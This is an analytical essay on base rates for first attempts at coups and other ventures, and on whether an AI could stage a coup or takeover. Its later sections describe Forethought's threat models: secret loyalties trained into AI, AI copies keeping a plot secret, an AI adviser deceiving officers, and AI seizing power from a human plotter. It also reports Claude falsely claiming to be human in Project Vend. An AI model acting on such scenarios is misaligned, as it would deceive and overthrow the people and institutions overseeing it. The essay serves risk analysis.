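| Insurgencies | Over weeks or months | Often, if the leaders escape | Some, often from a foreign sponsor |
| Sixteenth-century conquests | Within days of a battle | Sometimes, if an ally shelters the survivors | Mostly borrowed from allies |
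| Opening campaigns | Within days | For large or distant states | Varies greatly between states |
| First bombs and rockets | Quick when engineers test parts | Usually, before anyone relies on the machine | Large in state programmes, small in new companies |
| First companies | Over months, from customers | Usually | Until the money runs out |

About half of coups succeed, at least for a week, even though the plotters have hardly any chance to adapt. This suggests that adapting is not the main reason first-timers succeed. They can win with very little of it, particularly if they start from a strong position, as senior insiders do. Adapting matters more in longer ventures, which leave time to learn from a failure such as the Dieppe raid.

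### The size of the human advantage

The evidence suggests that general skill at adapting helps modestly. Training founders to test their ideas caused roughly one in ten to stop who would otherwise have carried on, and its effect on revenue is uncertain. Fire commanders adapt very well, but mostly by matching what they see to fires they have known. When the match failed, they became slower and needed outside help. Dörner's volunteers had no such experience, and most of those who governed Tanaland, a simulated region, ended in disaster. Long practice in something similar and room to make mistakes seem to help more.

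These studies all compare people with other people, so they can't detect an ability that everyone shares. Even the worst mayor of Lohhausen understood without instruction what a factory was and why residents might be angry. That common knowledge could be a large human advantage over a machine that lacked it. Direct comparisons, such as giving people and machines the same unfamiliar games, measure it better.

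## The part played by trust and social ties

A shopkeeper can test a new product alone, but someone plotting to take over a state needs officers to bring their units, guards to open gates and technicians to put him on the radio. He has to recruit some of them while the government can still arrest him, so his chances depend partly on whether he knows people who will keep quiet and turn up. It isn't obvious that an AI would know such people.

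### How secrecy limits a plot

Each recruit makes a plot stronger but also adds a chance of betrayal. If each person who knows of a plot has an independent 2% chance of giving it away, the chance that all *n* people keep quiet is 0.98ⁿ, or 49% for 35 people. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody can observe the real risk, but the table shows how much the result depends on this figure.

| Risk per person | 10 people know | 35 people know | 100 people know |
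| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 95% | 84% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 17% | Under 1% |

A plotter who can cut the risk of each person talking from 2% to 0.5% can let about four times as many people into the secret with the same chance of keeping it. People who refuse to join also count. If half of those he approaches say no, he has to approach 70 people to get 35 recruits, and at a 2% risk each, the chance that nobody talks falls to 24%.

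Real recruits are not independent. Two brothers are more likely than two strangers to make the same choice, so complete silence is more probable than the table suggests. But police who catch one brother know where to look for the other.

Plotters can also limit how many people know by telling most of them late. Castro told most of his 160 or so followers what their target was only hours before they attacked the barracks in 1953. If all of them had known for weeks, and each had a 2% chance of leaking the plan, the chance that nobody leaked it would have been about 4%. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's work on coups, describes a bolder method in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the top commanders together and announce that everyone present has already agreed, and nobody objects. Commanders who first hear of the coup in that room have had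 no chance to report it. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough if the other officers don't know how their colleagues feel, which follows from Singh's account of coups as coordination games.

### Kin, classmates and old comrades

Recruiting relatives and old friends is the usual way to lower the risk per person. In *Coup-Proofing*, the RAND analyst Quinlivan (1999) calls the basic unit of politics in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria the "community of trust", a group whose members are willing to act together. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, began his conquests with about sixty such men, who retook his family's seat in Riyadh in 1902. Iraq's Baath party relied on family and tribal contacts while it was out of power. After its coups of July 1968, three of the five members of the ruling council came from the town of Tikrit, and two of those three were related. By 1976 these ties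 embarrassed the leaders so much that they banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or home town.

Classmates can serve the same purpose. In South Korea, General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army in December 1979 with the help of a private club of officers, whose core came from his class at the military academy. One classmate, Roh Tae-woo, sent front-line troops to Seoul. A plotter who has known a classmate for years has a fair idea of what he will do. Someone who informs on a classmate or a cousin also has to live among their mutual friends or relatives afterwards.

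A group bound by this kind of trust can only grow so large. In Syria, the ruling Assad family belonged to the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12%. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been about 14 for every 1,000 inhabitants. He thinks a government that has to impose order by force may need 20. A small community can therefore seize a capital, but it usually needs outsiders to hold a hostile country.

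Rulers who took power through such networks know how to guard against them. According to Quinlivan, they put relatives in the posts that a coup would need, build a second army that reports directly to the ruler, and have several security agencies watch the officers and one another. The second army only has to be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the capital, not to win a civil war, so Saudi Arabia stationed its National Guard between Riyadh and the regular army.

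These measures seem to work. Powell (2017) cites several studies which found that rival, "mutually suspicious" forces make coups less likely. This is some evidence that the need for trust limits coups, though a second army also gives the ruler more firepower. Quinlivan's three regimes are weaker evidence because he chose them for having survived, but neither of the two that have since fallen was removed by a coup. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, and insurgents removed Bashar al-Assad in 2024.

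### Networks behind insurgencies

Insurgents have more time to build trust, but they too start with people they already know. In *Networks of Rebellion*, the political scientist Staniland compares groups in Afghanistan, Kashmir, Sri Lanka and South-East Asia, and argues that a group's early structure depends on its leaders' place in prewar political networks. Ties among the leaders let them make decisions together, ties between leaders and villages let them recruit and control local fighters, and groups with both kinds of ties are the most disciplined.

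According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, Staniland thinks networks of revolutionary plotters and militant activists are the most likely to produce a rebellion, though peasant associations and dissident student groups can too. Bowling leagues and alumni associations are among the least ready to rebel, so knowing and liking one another is not enough.

Money does not replace these ties. In *Organizing Insurgency*, Staniland argues that similar funding makes one group stronger and another undisciplined, depending on the social network each is built on. In *Explaining cohesion fragmentation and control in insurgent groups*, he argues that leaders who lack social ties to the local population will struggle to control their organisation, whatever its formal structure or political appeal. Guevara's experience in Bolivia fits this. But a strong network doesn't guarantee victory. The Tamil Tigers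 were among the most disciplined groups in Staniland's study, and they lost completely.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

Outsiders can sometimes acquire the ties they need. Mamluks were enslaved soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as boys, often from the Turkic peoples of the steppe, then converted, trained for years and freed. Rulers valued them because they had no relatives, land or tribe in the country and so depended on their master.

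In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, distrusted his relatives and bought up to a thousand enslaved boys. He housed them together on an island in the Nile, and they became a regiment called the Bahriyya. Growing up in the same barracks gave them comrades in place of the families they had lost. In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died that November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, hid his death with the help of a few officials while the Bahriyya helped to defeat the French. When al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to rule, he gave offices to his followers and threatened the regiment's leaders. A group from the regiment killed him on 2 May 1250.

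The killers at first made Shajar al-Durr ruler rather than openly claim the throne. Soon afterwards a mamluk named Aybak reigned alongside a child from the old dynasty. Mamluks then governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The conspirators were outsiders by birth, but by 1250 they were armed, stood close to the sultan and had fought side by side. Al-Salih's trust had put them in this position, and their obligation ended when he died. Their loyalty to one another was also limited. Aybak had the commander of the Bahriyya killed within four years, and many of the regiment's members fled to Syria. Not every corps of slave soldiers took the throne. The Ottoman janissaries overthrew several sultans but always accepted another member of the same dynasty.

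### The argument that an AI would lack standing

A sceptic can argue that an AI has no equivalent of these ties, since it has no cousins, classmates or service record. A recruit can't be sure that it shares his danger, or take revenge if it betrays him. People are also likely to report a stranger who invites them to overthrow the government. If each person has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that 35 recruits all stay silent is under 3%. So an AI that planned as well as any general might still fail to recruit the people it needed.

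The argument is sound for an AI that has to recruit conspirators itself. It is weaker if the AI has an influential human partner, as Cortés had in the rulers of Tlaxcala. Forethought mostly considers people who already hold office, such as heads of state, generals and the chief executives of AI companies, who would bring their own contacts and authority. It also considers a leader who wrongly believes that his AI systems are loyal to him, a mistake similar to the one al-Salih's family made about the Bahriyya. His coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves.

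### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to overcome that loyalty only because he needs soldiers. If autonomous weapons did the soldiers' work, he would need control of the weapons instead.

Forethought describes several ways someone could use AI to gain control of military force. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally, arguing that he is commander-in-chief. A developer could train systems to be secretly loyal to one person and to pass that loyalty on to their successors. An attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else could seize weapons the army had already deployed. A company could secretly build its own force, using AI systems and robots in place of the many workers who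 would now notice and report it. Davidson told AXRP that he knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons for a coup. He suggests that one reason is that it would need trained soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law.

The secrecy calculation also changes when the conspirators are copies of one AI system. If all the copies share the same loyalties, either all of them would expose the plot or none would. A 2% risk of exposure then stays at 2% however many copies take part, so 35 copies have a 98% chance of staying silent instead of 49%. Real copies would differ somewhat because they receive different instructions and face different situations. Using copies also creates a new danger for the plotter, because an inspector who finds a hidden loyalty in one copy has probably found it in all of them.

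All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time. The first three routes also depend on armies fielding large numbers of autonomous weapons. Forethought recommends that armies buy these weapons from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of them for a coup.

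### What the persuasion experiments add

An AI that still needs people might win them over by argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with a human persuader or a leading AI model, without being told which. In the first three, the persuader argued for a British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first experiment, 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

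AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote and how fast. It sent an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

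These results matter more for public opinion than for conspiracy. Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. That would be a large advantage in an election, but in a plot about half of the people approached would remain unconvinced and able to inform. Joining a coup is also a far bigger step than changing one's mind about a policy or giving away part of a pound. An officer deciding whether to join mainly wants to know whether the others will join and whether the recruiter will betray him, and a long list of facts about the government's failings would not tell him either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their human persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust.

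### Trust or human hands

Some of these obstacles exist only because a plot needs human hands, and machines could remove them. Others would remain.

| Obstacle | Where it comes from | If machines did the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruits may inform | The need for many hands | Mostly disappears |
| Soldiers may refuse orders | The need for many hands | Disappears where machines replace soldiers |
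| Other units may resist | Their expectations of who will win | Remains while people command them |
| Someone must hand over weapons, access or authority | Trust itself | Remains, but arises earlier |
| Workers may strike after the coup | The need for many hands | Remains until machines can run the economy |

Deception could overcome the third obstacle. Forethought imagines an army whose officers all consult the same AI adviser, which tells each of them at the same time that the coup already has the army's support. Officers who could contact one another without the AI would be harder to fool.

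The fourth is the one that depends on trust, and it may be easier for an AI to overcome than sceptics suppose. A colonel who joins a conspiracy knows that he is risking his life, so he wants the invitation to come from an old friend. An official who buys a navigation system for drones thinks he is doing his job, and he relies on tests and contracts. He doesn't know that there is a plot, so he has nothing to report. It is uncertain whether those tests would catch a hidden loyalty. Forethought expects detection methods to improve along with concealment methods, and is most worried about a developer so far ahead that nobody else can check its systems.

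## Attempts that the records leave out

Many coup plots end before anyone acts on them, for example because the officers lose their nerve or the police arrest them at home, and most lists of coup attempts leave these plots out. Researchers also miss some failures because plotters work in secret. The plots that go ahead tend to be the ones with the best odds, so the recorded success rate can overstate the chances of a plot that is still being planned.

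### Failures that nobody counted

Survivorship bias affects coup lists because a brief clash in a barracks is easier to overlook than a new ruler. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has kept searching for overlooked cases. Its edition covering the years to 2023 had 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. The edition of February 2026 has 472, 408 and 281. Only 29 of the 161 additional events, or 18%, are successes.

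Most of these events were already known. According to the Cline Center, 66 came from cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from a rival dataset called Colpus. Excluding conspiracies, the additions lowered the success rate only from 56% to 54%. Forgotten failures probably matter much more for the sixteenth century, when an expedition that starved or drowned might leave nobody to write about it.

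### Plans that never became attempts

In July 1940 Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion of Britain, and in September he postponed it indefinitely because his air force had not won control of the sky. Lists of failed invasions rightly omit it. But a general staff starting to plan a landing would want to know how many earlier plans were never carried out.

The best figures of this kind for coups come from Africa. The political scientist Patrick McGowan searched published sources for plots as well as attempts. Using his data, which run to 2001, Collier and Hoeffler's *Coup Traps* (2005) reports 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that went no further. Plotters therefore succeeded in 43% of attempts but only 24% of known plots. McGowan's own article, *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003), gives slightly lower counts and the same two rates.

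The 24% figure is rough, because researchers hear of a foiled plot only from the government that foiled it. Governments invent some plots, which makes the figure too low, and never hear of others, which makes it too high. Collier and Hoeffler think that invented plots did not distort their data, since much the same conditions predicted plots, attempts and successful coups. Undiscovered plots may be the larger gap, such as when an officer sounds out one friend and then drops the idea.

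Whether a study counts plots can change its success rate a good deal. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, used Cline Center data for 1950 to 2021 and found 839 cases in which a country had coup activity in a given year, of which 376 (45%) succeeded. Their failures include 198 conspiracies, and without these the rate would be 59%. They treat the conspiracies as coups with few participants and note that none succeeded. But the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" as the name of an outcome, alongside success and failed attempt, so a conspiracy could not have succeeded by definition, and the lack of successful ones is not evidence that small plots fail.

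### The launch threshold

The success rate of actual attempts probably overstates how often all plots would have succeeded, because plotters have every reason to abandon their worst plans. In Collier and Hoeffler's data, plots in poorer countries were more likely to become attempts, and those attempts were more likely to succeed, as one would expect if plotters go ahead where their chances are better. Qi's dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, reports a similar result from a statistical model of coups since 1950, in which the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone makes an attempt. That expected chance is a researcher's estimate, though, and plotters may have seen their situation differently.

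A little algebra gives the lowest chance at which an attempt is worth making. Suppose a plotter would gain *B* from success and lose *C* from failure, both compared with doing nothing, and let *p* be his chance of success. On average, moving is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *pB* is greater than *C* − *pC*, or in other words when *p*(*B* + *C*) is greater than *C*. So he should move when

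*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

This launch threshold is 50% if he stands to gain as much as he stands to lose, 25% if the gain is three times the loss, and 75% if the loss is three times the gain.

Because the formula compares each outcome with doing nothing, a plotter in danger has a low threshold. An officer who expects to be arrested next week has little more to lose by failing. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi 2024) gives the example of Idi Amin, who seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his command. A comfortable officer has a high threshold. Jonathan Powell, in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, expected generous spending on an army to make soldiers less willing to attempt a coup but better able to carry one out, which would mean fewer attempts and a higher success rate.

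Leaving out abandoned plots can greatly raise the recorded success rate. Suppose there are 1,000 plots, of which 900 have a 5% chance of success and 100 have a 55% chance. If all of them went ahead, 45 of the first group and 55 of the second would succeed, a rate of 10%. If the plotters can tell the two groups apart and act only when the chance of success is at least 50%, only the 100 stronger plots go ahead. The recorded success rate is then 55%, more than five times the rate for all plots.

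Suppose that governments learn to protect themselves, and 60 of the 100 good plots become as hopeless as the rest. The number of attempts falls from 100 to 40, but the recorded success rate stays at 55%, while the average chance of success across all plots drops to 7%. A steady success rate is therefore very weak evidence that coups are as easy as they used to be.

### Capozza's explanation

Real coups have roughly followed this pattern. There are far fewer attempts than during the Cold War, but Baker and colleagues describe the success rate as comparatively stable. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that the rate measures the plotters' ratio of risk to reward "rather than anything about the regimes they attack". In his account, a small core of plotters waits until its chances justify the danger, then acts. If those chances improve gradually, they are only just high enough when the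 plotters act, so the success rate ends up close to the lowest chance the plotters would accept. A rate near one half would then mean that plotters value what they might win about as much as what they might lose.

Capozza's model, like Singh's, treats a coup as a coordination problem among the elite. The outcome depends on weapons, command and closeness to the ruler, so extra people who bring none of these add nothing. The winners purge the losers, which gives undecided officers a reason to pick a side early instead of leaving the risk to others. A reputation for savagery can therefore help a coup's leaders, but only up to a point, because purges also harm those who carry them out and officers won't join a junta they fear too much.

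He also argues that the success rate is highest for the plotters with the least firepower. That may fit Albrecht and colleagues' finding that elite officers succeed in 76% of their attempts and combat officers, who lead the fighting units, in 29%. If each rate equals the lowest chance of success those plotters would accept, elite officers stand to lose about 3.2 times what they could gain, while combat officers stand to gain about 2.4 times what they could lose. This is plausible, because a defence minister is already much closer to the top than a captain. But elite officers may have better chances whatever the lowest chance they would accept.

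Nobody has measured *B* and *C*, and every success rate matches some ratio of loss to gain, so the theory can explain any rate after the fact. Testing it would require separate evidence of what plotters thought they were risking, and Capozza's theoretical working paper has not yet been tested this way. Qi avoids the problem by treating the two stakes as roughly equal, because both are enormous and neither can be measured. He then notes that the actual success rate, 49.9%, is close to the resulting threshold of 50%.

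The match is weaker than it looks. If every plotter needed at least a 50% chance of success and judged the odds correctly, some would launch with much better odds, and the average success rate would be clearly above one half. So some plotters must either accept worse odds or overrate their chances. Qi allows for irrational plotters and for those who act in self-defence.

Some evidence also counts against Capozza's claim that the rate reflects nothing about the regimes. If it depended only on the plotters' stakes, poverty should not affect it unless poverty changed the stakes. In Baker and colleagues' figures, successful coups happened on average less than six years after the last change of regime, and failed ones more than eleven. Perhaps a plotter's prospects sometimes improve suddenly, for example when a ruler dies or the army goes unpaid, so that he launches with odds far above his threshold.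 Venezuela's unbroken run of failed coups is also hard to reconcile with the idea that plotters judge their chances well.

Baker and colleagues derive the same formula from a global game, a coordination game in which each player has a slightly inaccurate impression of how strong the regime is. People join the coup if the regime looks weak enough to them, and a person who is exactly undecided believes that the chance of success is *C* / (*B* + *C*). But the model assumes that an attempt occurs whenever participants have something to gain, however strong the regime is. Baker and colleagues need this assumption to separate the effect of gains from the effect of strength. It rules out the waiting that is central to Capozza's account, and it means that the number of attempts can only fall because coups are worth less.

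The threshold also makes it risky to compare success rates across fields. About 21% of first-time founders with venture capital took their company public, while all eight states that openly tested an atomic bomb got a nuclear explosion the first time. This gap could arise even if founding a company were no harder than building a bomb, because a founder has less to lose by failing and so can try at poor odds, while a government has strong reasons to wait until it is nearly sure. By the same logic, an AI with less to lose than a general would attempt a coup at worse odds, and would fail more often even if equally skilled.

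### Learning from survivors

The missing failures can also mislead people about which methods work. Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, analysed the problem in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn 5% a year. Of another 100 that take big risks, half earn 30% and half lose 20%, so they also average 5%. If the losers go out of business, an observer sees only 50 risky companies, all earning 30%, and concludes that boldness pays. Denrell argues that, for the same reason, unreliable and poorly informed practices can look better than careful ones.

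Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought a person would also need those qualities "to fail spectacularly". Castro's persistence after the failed barracks attack does not by itself explain his victory, because Guevara was persistent too and his later campaigns failed.

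Better records would not entirely solve this, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it ended. Denrell says that we call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. Cortés disabled his ships before he marched into Mexico, and later generations admired his nerve. Nine years later, Narváez left his ships behind in Florida against his treasurer's advice and became an example of bad leadership.

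### Choosing the cases to compare

A base rate also depends on the reference class, and selection makes that class harder to choose. A narrower class is more like the case at hand but has fewer examples. A plotter in Venezuela could use the world rate or his own country's rate of zero, which is based on 13 attempts.

Many recorded coup attempts were against easy targets. Qi reports that military regimes made up 5.6% of country-years since 1950 but faced over 22% of coup attempts, while dominant-party regimes made up 22.6% of country-years and faced 16.7% of attempts. Per year in power, military regimes therefore faced more than five times as many attempts as dominant-party regimes. The success rate across all these attempts is a poor guide to the odds of a coup succeeding in a stable state, where hardly anyone has tried.

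The right reference class also depends on what has already happened. If tanks are outside the palace, the relevant figure is the success rate of coup attempts, around one half. If a colonel is only sounding out his friends, it is the success rate of plots, which in Africa was at most 24% if many plots went undiscovered. The same distinction applies between an AI that has openly turned on its operators and one that might later.

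The table lists the main gaps in the six bodies of evidence. The last column gives the likely error for someone who has just begun to plan.

| Venture | Recorded success rate | What is missing | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coups | About 50%, for a week in power | Abandoned and foiled plots | Too high |
| Insurgencies | 29% of 89 large insurgencies, 16 of them unfinished | Groups that the police broke up early | Too high |
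| Sixteenth-century conquests | No reliable rate, only famous victories | Forgotten failures, and conquests that rulers refused to attempt | Victories look too typical |
| Opening campaigns | Initiators won 55% of wars, 1815–1991 | Invasions called off, and gains made without a war | Unclear |
| First bombs and rockets | Eight of eight first bomb tests, about half of brand-new rockets | Programmes that ended before a test or a flight | Too high |
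| First companies | About 21% went public | Founders who never raised venture capital | Too high |

Unlike the other records, war records omit successes as well as failures. Germany took over Austria in March 1938 without a battle, so lists of wars that require 1,000 battle deaths omit the takeover. A strong enough aggressor may not have to fight, and the wars that do take place are partly those in which the defender thought it had a chance.

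### Choosing the moment as a skill

A plotter might reply that the recorded rate is the right one for him, because he too will wait until the odds are good. In the example of 1,000 plots, someone who can tell a 55% plot from a 5% plot does have a 55% chance whenever he acts, largely because he turns down the other nine plots out of ten.

But that skill has to be very good. Suppose plotters recognise 80 of the 100 good plots and mistake only 5% of the 900 bad ones, or 45 plots, for good. They launch 125 attempts, of which about 46 succeed. Because there are so many bad plots, even this small error rate reduces the success rate from 55% to 37%. If most real plots are hopeless, a success rate near one half suggests that coup plotters judge their chances well, but nobody knows how many are hopeless. The evidence from wars is mixed. Reiter credits democracies' high success rate partly to their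 caution, while initiators in general have won only a third of their wars since 1945.

Waiting is also risky, because conspirators may be arrested before the best moment to act, and that moment may never come. If a conspiracy runs a 2% risk of discovery each month, its chance of staying hidden for two years is about 62%.

Plotters who can wait for a good plan are more likely to succeed. If one plan in ten is good, a plotter who considers ten plans has a 65% chance of finding a good one. If he launches the first good plan he finds, his overall chance of success is 36%, against 10% for a plan picked at random. Few conspiracies could survive abandoning nine plans, since each leaves behind people who know about it. A government can abandon as many as it likes. Philip II, for example, lost nothing by refusing to invade China.

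## What AI trained on recorded history brings to a first attempt

A plotter who plans to wait for good odds has to recognise them, which is hard for someone who has never attempted a coup. An AI attempting its first coup might do better, because its training could have included accounts of nearly every coup, campaign and company described in print.

### What the written record gives

A general planning a first amphibious landing may have studied a dozen earlier ones, while a language model's training data can cover far more, along with the defenders' memoirs, the engineering of harbours and the languages of everyone involved. This advantage should be greatest in ventures that are new to the actor but that others have tried before.

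An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that capable beginners can get far with published information. The Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only public information. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought would probably work. They didn't have to build it, so the experiment tested only the work that can be done on paper.

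People attempting something for the first time can also learn from history. Pizarro could ask Cortés for advice, and coup plotters have been able to buy Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* since 1968. But the West African officers whom Singh interviewed saw little use in foreign examples, so an AI that has read a hundred times as much as a colonel may know only a little more that would help him stage a coup.

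Training on a text also doesn't guarantee that a model can recall it. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a test of factual recall in November 2026, scoring 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. If wrong answers subtract as much as right answers add, a model that attempted every question would score 54 by getting 77% right and 23% wrong. A planner that misremembered precedents at that rate would need to check each one before relying on it.

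### What the record lacks

Some skills are never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Britain's atomic bomb project likewise included people who had worked at Los Alamos. An AI trained on a plotter's memoir may not learn how he judged that a particular major would keep quiet, because he may not have known himself.

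Failures are missing from the record too. An AI that noticed the resulting bias towards famous winners could correct for it, as a careful historian does, but it couldn't recover the methods of plotters who told nobody.

A coup also depends on current local facts, such as which colonel quarrelled with the chief of staff last week. An AI with internet access can read this morning's news, but there may be no written record of the quarrel. The AI would learn more of these facts if armies and ministries used it every day, because officials would tell it about them.

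The last difficulty is that opponents can learn from the same history. Rulers who came to power in coups know which posts to give their relatives to guard against another coup, and the American instructors who trained Guevara's pursuers had studied the Cuban revolution too. The conquerors Kokotajlo describes did well partly because their opponents lacked comparable experience. An AI would have that kind of advantage over people without an equally good AI, but a much smaller one over a government that had its own.

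### ARC-AGI-3

Experiments can show how well models cope with situations that recorded history doesn't cover. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It has 135 small puzzle games, played on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps the rest private. People with no prior knowledge have solved all 135.

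The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, uses this count because it covers both exploring a game and carrying out a plan. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. For each completed level, the human baseline's number of actions is divided by the AI's, and the result is squared to give a level score of up to 1.15. Levels are weighted by their number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. For example, if a model completes the first three levels of a five-level game, matching the baseline on levels 1 and 3 but taking twice as many actions on level 2, those levels earn 1, 0.25 and 1. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5, which is divided by the total weight of 15 to give a score of 30%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 40%.

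"Humans can solve it" is a looser standard than it sounds, since OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

In March 2026 no leading model reached 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. After ARC Prize revised its figures in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the second set, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

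### Why the two scores differ

The two figures come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees at each step. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense the history when it grows too long.

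| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work the game out again at each move from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, but François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, agreed that general settings open to every customer are acceptable,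 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard conditions, as many news reports did. Both points are right, but the headline goes too far. The added features contain no hints about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar ones when it scored 38.3%, though on a different set of games. The model must account for much of the difference.

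The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is probably a better guide to what an AI could do in a real venture, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and anyone using an AI for something important would let it do the same.

### Adaptation or practice at puzzles

These scores don't prove that a model learned everything during the game. Anthropic finished Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though it has not explained the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common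 mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, and the first result looks more like recognition, the skill of Klein's fire commanders, than discovery.

An earlier test by ARC Prize and Duke University showed an extreme case of preparation that didn't transfer. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

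The low scores of early 2026 may have misled people in the opposite direction. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are essentially spatial. Still, much of the difficulty in March may have come from having to see shapes in a grid of coloured squares, which planning a coup does not require.

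Even so, ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence that present systems can adapt to rules they haven't been told. Astra was scored on 55 private games, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the games are easy to learn from, because the rules never change, every action gets an immediate response, and a mistake means only a few extra moves. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not capture the open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra matches people in general.

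### Running a shop

A shop is a messier test because customers haggle and suppliers deliver late. In 2025 Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude lost money, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter instructions, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

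One of the most useful changes was a rule that the AI check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Another AI, acting as its manager, helped much less, approving requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The AIs were still easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. That law is probably in any large model's training data, but neither AI mentioned it. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave more like friends than shopkeepers.

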